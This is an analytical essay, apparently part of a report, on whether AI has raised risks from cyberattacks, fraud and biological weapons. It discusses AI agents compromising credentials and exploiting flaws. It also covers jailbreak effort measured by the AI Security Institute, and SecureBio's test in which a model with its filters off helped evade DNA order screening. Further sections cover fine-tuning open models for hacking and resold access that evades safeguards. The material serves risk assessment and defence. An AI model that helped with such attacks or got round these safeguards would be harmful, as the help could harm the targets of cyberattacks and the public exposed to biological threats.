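Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. But Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the autumn rise in attacks, because those attacks used old weaknesses.

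Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven reports to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count includes attacks of every kind. A single break-in at a shared supplier can also produce dozens of reports, because each affected customer has to file one, and 16 days is too short a period to rule out such a cluster.

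Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers in late 2025 had used AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware more productively. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use. In September, it found that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). That month, one criminal's AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

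Google bases these reports partly on the work of Mandiant, a business it owns that investigates break-ins for clients. Security companies see many attacks in detail, but their caseloads are a poor measure of how many attacks occur. A company investigates more cases when it wins more clients, and small organisations that can't afford an investigator rarely appear in its figures.

On 5 December, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Only a month earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* had predicted that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on such systems within two years. The FBI's warning is about attempts, and an attempt to break into a power company's office computers may not affect the power supply.

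### Fraud

Fraudsters mostly need to be persuasive, and language models have been good at persuasive writing for years. If a lack of persuasive writing had been limiting fraud, losses should have started rising soon after ChatGPT was released in November 2022.

The US Federal Trade Commission has long tracked reports of impersonation scams, in which someone pretends to be a relative, a bank, a company or an official. Victims reported losing $1.2 billion in 2020, $2.3 billion in 2021, $2.6 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Reported losses nearly doubled in 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released. They rose by about 13% from 2022 to 2024, and roughly half of that rise was inflation.

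The series counts the same kind of crime in the same way each year, and nobody has to decide whether AI was involved. But it depends on victims reporting the crime, and most probably don't. If the share who report had fallen, the series would understate the growth. It also can't show what would have happened without AI, since banks and phone companies were improving their defences over the same period. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that chatbots quickly caused a very large increase in this kind of fraud. They end before the arrival of the agents and much better voice and video tools of 2025 and 2026, so they can't rule out a later increase.

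The figures are compatible with Bengio and colleagues' judgement about phishing and deepfakes if fraudsters mainly used AI for scams they would have attempted anyway.

Some frauds would have been very difficult without AI. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which deepfakes impersonated senior colleagues. Without AI, a skilled forger could have faked an email from the finance director, but not a live meeting with several people the employee recognized.

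AI has also let people hold jobs they weren't qualified for. North Korea has long placed workers in remote technology jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the state. Training them took years, which limited how many it could send. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes workers who couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, but passed interviews and kept their jobs. This may be the best published example of a skill bottleneck disappearing. The harm per worker is modest, though the wages can help pay for North Korea's weapons programmes.

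### What the UK government expected in 2023

In October 2023 the UK government published a forecast, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*. The government expected AI to amplify existing risks more than create new ones, and to sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It considered digital risks, including cyberattacks, fraud and impersonation, the most likely to materialise, but thought AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025.

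The prediction about existing risks has held up well. Three years later, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes almost the same judgement, that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

The prediction about automation was barely right. People still made the critical decisions in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in late 2025. The forecast gave no grounds for reassurance about the years after 2025, since a year later both Astra models didn't need people to make such decisions.

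The government seems to have been roughly right about the kind of harm, but the sharp increase in scale probably came later than it forecast, perhaps by a year. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ran to December 2025, could not establish that AI had increased the overall scale of cyberattacks, and the NCSC dates a marked rise to September 2026. The absence of a visible increase in 2024 and 2025 was therefore probably poor evidence that none was coming.

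### How anyone knows that AI was involved

The company that runs a model has the best view of what the model did, because it can read the attacker's requests and the model's answers. Anthropic's cases rest mainly on these records. But a company knows only about the misuse it catches among its own users. It often can't see what happened on the victim's network, and it sees nothing when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

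Investigators sometimes find the attacker's own files. The criminal in Amazon's case had left AI-generated attack plans and code on a publicly accessible server. Such evidence is strong, but it comes mostly from careless attackers, who may also be less skilled. More careful attackers who got just as much help from AI would leave less to find.

Victims usually have the least evidence of whether an attacker used AI. They may infer that an AI agent attacked them because the intruder worked very quickly, searched everything or left traces of a known framework. The NCSC says that current frameworks are "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may not be. Ordinary scanning software is also fast and thorough, so some attacks that look like the work of AI may not be. A phishing email written by a model looks much like one written by a person. Counts of AI-assisted attacks can therefore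 be too high for intrusions and too low for phishing.

Many of the organisations that report these attacks also sell protection against them. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) presents the company's November findings alongside its AI defence product. Anthropic sells models to security teams, and a story about the misuse of a powerful model also advertises the model's power. But the same story shows regulators and customers that criminals got past Anthropic's safeguards, so the company's incentives are mixed.

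Government agencies don't sell security products, but they do want organisations to spend more on security, and the NCSC has called for this in its warnings. The agreement between Google, Amazon, Anthropic and the NCSC is good evidence that attackers increasingly use AI, but much weaker evidence of how much they use it, because none of the four has published a count that outsiders can check.

Publicity can also raise the number of attacks recorded as AI-assisted. Once an agency has named a framework and described its traces, defenders look for them and record some attacks as AI-assisted that they would otherwise have recorded as ordinary break-ins. One way to check for this is to use a measure that doesn't depend on identifying AI, such as VulnCheck's count of exploited software flaws. By mid-November, that count was already about 50% higher than the total for all of 2025, which supports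 the view that something real has changed, though late discoveries complicate the comparison.

Even a perfect count of AI-assisted attacks would include substitution, where attackers use AI for attacks they would have made anyway. In an invented example, a country has 1,000 serious attacks one year, 50 of them using AI, and 1,100 the next, 400 of them using AI. AI-assisted attacks rise eightfold, but total attacks rise by only 10%, because many attackers have switched to AI. The NCSC's marked rise refers to AI-assisted attacks, so substitution could in principle explain much of it. The jump in Japan's reports, which cover all unauthorised access, is harder to explain by substitution alone.

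### What the familiar weaknesses imply

The NCSC found that the attackers in the autumn exploited no new kind of weakness, and that their agents used tools already available to typical attackers. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen.

Sceptics can reasonably take this finding as support, because AI did not make an attack possible if a competent criminal could have carried it out with the same tools. The finding also fits earlier evidence that amateurs could already use many methods before AI.

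But an attack can be possible for years without happening. Suppose a company has accidentally published a password to one of its systems, and criminals have a 2% chance of finding it each year. If AI agents search so cheaply and thoroughly that the chance rises to 40%, the company is 20 times as likely to suffer a break-in this way, even though the weakness hasn't changed. The NCSC similarly warns that agents can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

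The finding is therefore better evidence of what kind of effect AI has had than of how large that effect is. So far, AI seems to have mainly helped attackers try more organisations and search each one more thoroughly, and to have done less to help them beat good defences. A company with security staff can therefore still protect itself from most of these attacks with measures those staff have been recommending for years.

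### More attacks, but no known severe incident

No publicly documented AI-assisted cyberattack or fraud appears to have met either of California's numerical thresholds for a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Arup fraud cost about 2.5% of the financial threshold. If all 17 victims in the 2025 extortion case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, or less than 1%. Damage from the espionage cases is harder to estimate, since stolen secrets can do harm years later, but nobody has published an estimate near $1 billion.

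Small crimes can add up to large losses. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impersonation scams in 2024, across hundreds of thousands of separate reports. A society could reasonably care more about that total than about one spectacular attack. But including it in an estimate of severe incidents would confuse frequency with severity, because the total doesn't come from a single severe incident.

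The extortion case shows that the same break-in can cause very different amounts of harm. The victims included healthcare organisations and emergency services. Locking their systems could have delayed treatment, but the attacker instead threatened to publish their data. The access would have allowed either, so the harm was limited by how the attacker chose to make money.

A severe attack can exploit a basic mistake rather than a novel weakness. In February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a system at Change Healthcare that didn't require a second form of identification. The company processes payments for much of the American health system. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, estimated that the attack cost about $3 billion that year, although most of this was for disruption and recovery, and some of it might not count as property damage under California's law. In 2017, before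 general-purpose chatbots existed, the NotPetya malware caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide. The baseline for severe cyber incidents is therefore well above zero, and AI agents are good at finding the kind of basic mistake that let the attackers into Change Healthcare.

How much additional attacks raise the chance of a severe incident depends on whom they hit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 10,000 serious break-ins a year and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a severe incident. The expected number of severe incidents is then 0.5 a year, and the chance of at least one is about 39%. If AI doubles the number of break-ins and the new ones are just as likely to become severe, that chance rises to about 63%. If the new ones mostly hit small, poorly defended organisations and are only a tenth as likely to become severe, it rises to about 42%.

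The firewall case looks more like the milder version, because the attacker took whatever was easy and gave up on the rest. The FBI's warning about critical infrastructure is a reason to worry about the more severe one. It isn't yet possible to tell from the record since September which is right, because even at the highest of these rates, there would be a 78% chance of no severe incident in a three-month period.

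## Can safeguards on models restore the barriers?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the two Astra models on Zero Energy with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A capable model lowers a barrier only for people who can get it to help them. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of success but only one attacker in five can get its help, the average chance rises by 20% instead of 100%. Providers use safeguards to try to keep that share small. The effect of safeguards also depends on whether the other four attackers can find a similar model elsewhere.

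### Layers of safeguards

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can check every request and refuse to serve a customer. Providers usually combine several layers of protection.

| Layer | How it works | Main cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model itself to decline harmful requests | Skill and time, to find a request that the model will answer |
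| Separate filters | Other software checks requests and answers, and can block them even if the model would comply | More skill and time, because the attacker has to get past the model and the filter together |
| Account monitoring | The provider looks for suspicious activity, sometimes afterwards, and restricts or bans accounts | Risk of discovery, and the trouble of getting new accounts |
| Vetted access | Only customers whom the provider has checked can use the most sensitive abilities | Time and money for a convincing false identity, which may leave a trail |

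OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes versions of all four for GPT-6 Astra, the first model that the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky face stricter limits, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work.

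Refusals alone do little against someone who can keep trying. If, for example, one request in ten gets through, a patient attacker will eventually get an answer. If each refusal also carries a one in five chance of a ban, the attacker gets an answer from only about 36% of accounts before losing them, and so needs about three accounts on average. Needing three accounts is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity, but a minor one if each requires only an email address. In one of the biological cases that Anthropic published in September, a banned operator returned within days.

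### SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

A strong layer of safeguards can hide a weak one, because a user who gets no answer usually can't tell which layer blocked it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one case. On 26 October, three weeks before the model's public release, OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation access to several versions with different safeguards.

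One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. These checks are among the few defences that work no matter how good an attacker's advice is, so help evading them could be more dangerous than a clear explanation of virology.

With the separate filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, while previous OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. The new model sometimes swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, but SecureBio warned that the user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request with the filters still off. Every version with full production safeguards refused every request throughout the assessment.

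The public was therefore never exposed to the weak version, but if it had been, only the filters would have protected it. If two independent layers each let through one harmful request in 20, one in 400 gets past both. If one layer blocks almost nothing, close to one in 20 gets through. SecureBio also pointed out that attackers may find ways around filters and that providers can switch them off for trusted customers, either of which leaves only the model's own refusals.

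A version with no biological safeguards scored 69.8% on the same test, so the model refused because of its safeguards, not because it lacked the ability. But refusing every request in a fixed set doesn't show how long the safeguards would last against an expert determined to defeat them.

### How long experts take

AISI's specialists try to get prohibited answers out of models and record how much effort it takes. They look especially for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The report also says AISI found weaknesses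 in every system it tested.

The increase is 40-fold, but 40 times ten minutes is less than seven hours, which is still a fairly small obstacle for an expert. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the AISI team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* covers what seems to be the same exercise and reports that the method worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards, so getting such advice from its current models may take longer than six hours.

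On RAND's scale of attackers, even an amateur can spend several days on an operation. But amateurs lack the testers' skill, and more time may not make up for that. However, someone only has to find a universal jailbreak once. If they sell it, the buyer needs almost no skill to use it until the provider notices and fixes the vulnerability. How fast a provider responds can therefore matter as much as how long its safeguards initially resisted attack.

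The strength of safeguards also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's testing team described a model that took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. According to the talk, safeguards have improved because companies put effort and money into them, and more capable models aren't automatically harder to misuse. Companies have evidently spent more on preventing biological weapons than on preventing some other harms. Those priorities are sensible, but they mean that a single figure for a model's safety can mislead.

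### When attackers have the model itself

Providers lose most of these layers when they publish a model's parameters, because filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Safeguards on a closed model therefore restrict access to its abilities only until an open-weight model matches them. In the latest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. AISI had put the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

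The estimated gap between open-weight and closed models can vary considerably with the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of eight to ten months where the questions were private and four to six months where they were public. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, which would make open-weight models look better on those tests than they are. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

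A gap in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is, because models gain more in seven months when they are improving quickly, as they did in 2026. AISI cautioned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

But many attacks don't need the best model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, about the upper limit of an amateur's budget on RAND's scale. Open-weight models can also be far cheaper for tasks they can do. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal has good reason to choose the cheaper model for a job it can do, even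 if the other one has no safeguards.

### Feyospace-v1

Estimates of the gap usually describe models as their developers released them, but other people can train an open-weight model further. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how an independent team of seven trained three fairly small open-weight models on programming and hacking tasks, then tested them on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities.

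All three did better after the extra training, with success rates rising by about 24% on average. The best reached 63.24%, which put it tenth on the public leaderboard on 1 September. Gains on hacking competitions were smaller, at about 10% on average.

The result makes the gap look less secure. A small group without a leading company's budget can add abilities that the original developer left out. Some of the training examples also came from closed models, whose providers had tried to prevent such use, so safeguards on the best models didn't fully stop their abilities from passing to open ones.

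It doesn't show that novices can do the same. The team assembled more than 164,000 checked examples and clearly knew a lot about hacking and machine learning. But a novice doesn't have to repeat the training if a specialist shares the finished model. Li and colleagues say they will publish their training examples, which would also save the next team much of the work.

### Resold access

People can also use a closed model through someone else's account. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of go-between services called "transfer stations", which evade safeguards and make users harder to trace. The advisory is about Chinese companies that copy American models' abilities, but criminals could use the same kind of service.

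Reselling access to a model weakens account monitoring and vetting the most, because the provider sees the reseller's account and not the customer using it. If hundreds of customers share one account, it is also harder for the provider to notice that one of them is working through the steps of an attack. The model's refusals and the provider's filters should still apply to each request.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that restricted access and high costs were becoming less of an obstacle for criminals, partly because underground markets sell models with their safeguards already defeated. The security company Rapid7 (2026) also found stolen AI accounts on sale, but described the trade as volatile and full of hype. Some sellers repackage a public model and charge far more for it. Buyers who can't tell a useful service from a fraud may waste their money,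 so some of the barrier remains for novices.

Cheap open models and illegal resellers both contributed to the autumn's rise in attacks, according to the NCSC warning that Martin reported. An attacker needs a hacking framework to organise the attack and a model to make the decisions, and can now get both without a provider checking who they are.

### Artex after its removal

Artex, the most prominent of these frameworks, shows how hard it is to withdraw a tool once people have copies. Its developer removed the code from GitHub, the main site for sharing software, on 8 October, but an English translation went up there the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 control panels, or consoles, that Artex users had left visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared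 after the removal.

These figures count consoles, not attackers. Many of the consoles belong to researchers and professional testers, and a console that moves to a new address counts twice. Half of the consoles were reachable for about eight days or less. But the count leaves out anyone who hid their console, as a careful criminal would.

The figures also don't show that removing Artex made it more popular, although The Hacker News presents the increase as the opposite of what the removal was meant to achieve. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, so most of the 831 that appeared before the removal probably dated from September and early October. Artex was already spreading fast, and reports of its use in attacks would have drawn more attention to it. The removal came too late to stop the spread. A developer who regretted publishing an open-weight model would also be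 too late to stop its spread by removing it.

### Buying time or burdening legitimate users

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Vetted access is meant to give defenders this head start, and six or seven months is long enough for a large software company to repair many flaws.

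The time is much less helpful to those who can't use it, such as open-source projects with a backlog of reported flaws and owners of equipment that no longer gets updates. Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Safeguards also create problems, mostly for people who mean no harm. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants and acknowledged that they can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

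It is hard to stop attackers without also blocking many legitimate users, because legitimate users far outnumber attackers. Suppose a million people ask a model for help with security, 1,000 of them are attackers, and safeguards block 95% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else. The safeguards block 950 attackers and 9,990 legitimate users. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers then switch to an open-weight model that works just as well, the safeguards have stopped only 95 attackers and blocked about 105 legitimate users for each one.

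The attackers who switch are also likely to be the more skilled ones. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees with those who say "the genie is out of the bottle", because free models are already very useful for several kinds of hacking.

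Defenders use free models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. He thinks the industry shouldn't release dangerous abilities openly. So far, the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover only certain closed models, which leaves out the models with the fewest safeguards.

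For fraud and routine hacking, the sceptical view of safeguards seems right. Free models can already write a convincing email or search a network for forgotten passwords, and the attackers in the autumn relied on familiar weaknesses like these. Stricter refusals on the best closed models would mainly hinder legitimate users. Account monitoring is still worthwhile because it produces much of the public evidence about how criminals use AI.

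The case for delay is much stronger for attacks on well-defended systems. Only the newest closed models have broken into Zero Energy, and the companies most able to use a delay, such as browser and operating-system makers, also write software that billions of people depend on. A few months of restricted access could prevent a lot of harm if repairs reach users before open-weight models catch up.

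Neither view fits biological weapons well. A delay of several months is too short to prepare vaccines or improve ventilation in many buildings, though governments could use it to require stricter checks on DNA orders. Some of the protection may already be gone. OpenAI's o3 outperformed most virologists at troubleshooting in 2025. If open-weight models trail in biology by about the four months that Epoch AI estimated for general ability in May, they have probably reached that level since. That inference is uncertain, because AISI warns against applying its own cyber estimate to other fields.

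Safeguards on the best models would then block only the additional help that newer models provide. That could still include help with evading DNA checks, where GPT-6.2 Astra did well without its safeguards. Blocking legitimate users is also easier to justify here than for fraud, because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people. Blocking 105 biologists to stop one person who might release a pathogen could be reasonable, especially if vetted access lets most of the biologists resume their work.

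## How much should these effects raise an estimate of likelihood?

Anyone deciding whether a safeguard is worth the trouble it causes legitimate users needs some idea of how much risk there is to reduce. Researchers have tried to estimate this risk by modelling attacks step by step and by asking experts for the probability of a severe event. Companies and regulators mostly avoid giving a probability and instead set thresholds that trigger precautions once a model can do certain things.

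### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed model comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 it applied the four-factor equation to nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, dropped the unrealistic and near-identical combinations, and kept nine, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states.
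2. Break each scenario into factors. They divided the chance of success into stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines.
3. Estimate the baseline. They used crime reports, industry surveys and past cases to put a value on each factor, assuming that AI gave attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability. From more than 20 benchmarks they picked Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.
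5. Estimate the uplift. Experts judged, for example, how likely a gang would be to complete a certain stage if it had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates. A computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values together and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

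The fifth step is slow. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, each made 50 estimates, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their disagreements and answered again. According to SaferAI's own summary, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The researchers therefore used human experts for only one scenario, and had a language model play five experts for all nine scenarios.

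### Ransomware against small companies

The human experts assessed a scenario in which a gang of about ten people carries out a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in the company's website, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assumed that ten such gangs each attack 200 companies a year and succeed 6.4% of the time, which makes 128 successful attacks a year in total. Each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, since only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. The losses total about $102 million a year. As a check, they calculated that each gang member would earn perhaps $150,000 after costs, which seemed plausible to them.

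The table compares this baseline with the language model's estimates for the AI of late 2025 and for "saturation", meaning AI that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. In the AI columns, the first four rows give the language model's most likely value for each factor. The fifth row gives the product of these values, calculated as the researchers did for the baseline.

| | No help from AI | AI of late 2025 | Saturation |
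|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Average damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of the four | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Most likely total in the simulation | not given | $103 million | $196 million |
| 5th to 95th percentile in the simulation | not given | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

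Murray and colleagues measure uplift by comparing average losses from the simulation, and by that measure both levels of AI increase the expected loss. Multiplying the most likely values of the factors gives losses more than double the baseline. They warn that this method is statistically unsound, although they used it to calculate the $102 million baseline. Because the estimates are so uncertain and lopsided, the simulation's most likely total is much lower than the product, at $103 million. Comparing that total with the baseline would therefore suggest that AI had added nothing.

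The true increase could also be much larger than the table suggests. The human experts' estimates of uplift in this scenario were far higher than the language model's, sometimes more than ten times as high.

The column for late 2025 is also out of date. At that time, the best model solved 55% of Cybench. By July 2026, the best model solved about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). On that benchmark, at least, AI has almost reached the level SaferAI treated as hypothetical.

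### What the nine scenarios showed

AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The expected loss fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states. The explanation generated by the language model was that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers. But its estimates also had narrower ranges than the baseline, which excluded very high values and lowered the average, so the result is poor evidence that AI makes state espionage less dangerous.

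None of the four factors dominated in every scenario. In some, most of the uplift came from additional attackers, and in others it came from a higher chance of success or more damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts predicted that police attention and limited infrastructure would hold it down. That prediction now looks doubtful, since the clearest effect of AI agents in the attacks of 2026 was to let attackers try many more organisations.

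The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and how much damage each would do. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. But their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Tests of AI models provide little information about these quantities, so better tests alone wouldn't settle the disagreement.

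Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and think their models are better suited to comparisons, such as which stage of an attack AI helps with most. They assumed that every attacker had full access to the AI and that defenders would not improve, which probably biases the estimates upward. The language model's conservative answers about quantities probably bias them downward. Nobody has yet checked their models against records of real incidents.

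A commenter on SaferAI's summary argued that asking experts directly for the total yearly damage would be more accurate than multiplying separate factors, which misses how attackers and defenders react. If an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more to stop it. An expert can take both reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people answering a broad question may be imagining different situations. It agreed that treating attackers and defenders as unchanging was probably its models' biggest drawback, and said it would like to use both methods.

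The commenter seems right about the total, but a single overall estimate doesn't show which stage of an attack to defend. Nuclear safety offers some evidence that detailed models are useful even when their totals are wrong. In 1975 a US government study estimated the probability of reactor accidents for the first time, and in 1979 the regulator rejected some of its findings. But the study had correctly identified seemingly minor faults as a major source of danger, and such faults led to the Three Mile Island accident that same year.

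### Forecasts of human-caused epidemics

Biological attacks have been too rare to provide a good baseline, so estimates depend even more on judgement. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biosecurity or biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

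| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of DNA customers and orders | 0.4% |

The experts therefore expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, but only if combined with checks outside the AI industry, such as DNA manufacturers screening their customers. AI companies can't require every manufacturer to do this.

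Most of the panel expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implied that the experts should have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as they learned this.

A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't respond that strongly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in connection with the Active Site laboratory trial. Respondents' median probability for an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was again 0.3%. The people and the question were slightly different, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result, but a fivefold rise should still have been visible.

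After learning that AI had not significantly helped novices in the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%.

The respondents behind these medians disagreed widely. In the first round, a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, so only part of the 0.3% concerns deliberate attacks.

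The forecasters' record does not suggest an obvious correction either. Experts greatly underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test, and then overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. They may have been too slow to expect new abilities, while assuming too readily that those abilities would help an attacker.

A conditional forecast should raise an estimate only in proportion to the chance that the condition is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that current models give novices a fivefold advantage in the laboratory, and puts the yearly risk at 0.7% if they do and 0.3% if they don't. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 0.3%, or 0.38%. Quoting only the 0.7% would make that person's estimate seem nearly twice as high as it is.

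Luca Righetti's 2025 model for GovAI breaks the same kind of risk into parts, but only for attacks by individuals or very small groups. In its scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02–1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15–13%). Eleven reviewers of the model gave median estimates of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it.

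Righetti estimates that the number of people able to make such a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but that the chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold. One reason is that Righetti assumes the newcomers are less likely to try. The assumed rate is 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biologists with doctorates and 0.06 for science graduates who have AI. Amodei's suggestion that unskilled attackers might be the most dangerous implies that the newcomers would be more likely to try, which would make the increase in the chance of an epidemic larger.

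Righetti's results are similar to those of the 2025 survey, but the two aren't independent. Righetti co-wrote the full survey paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and used forecasting data to build the model.

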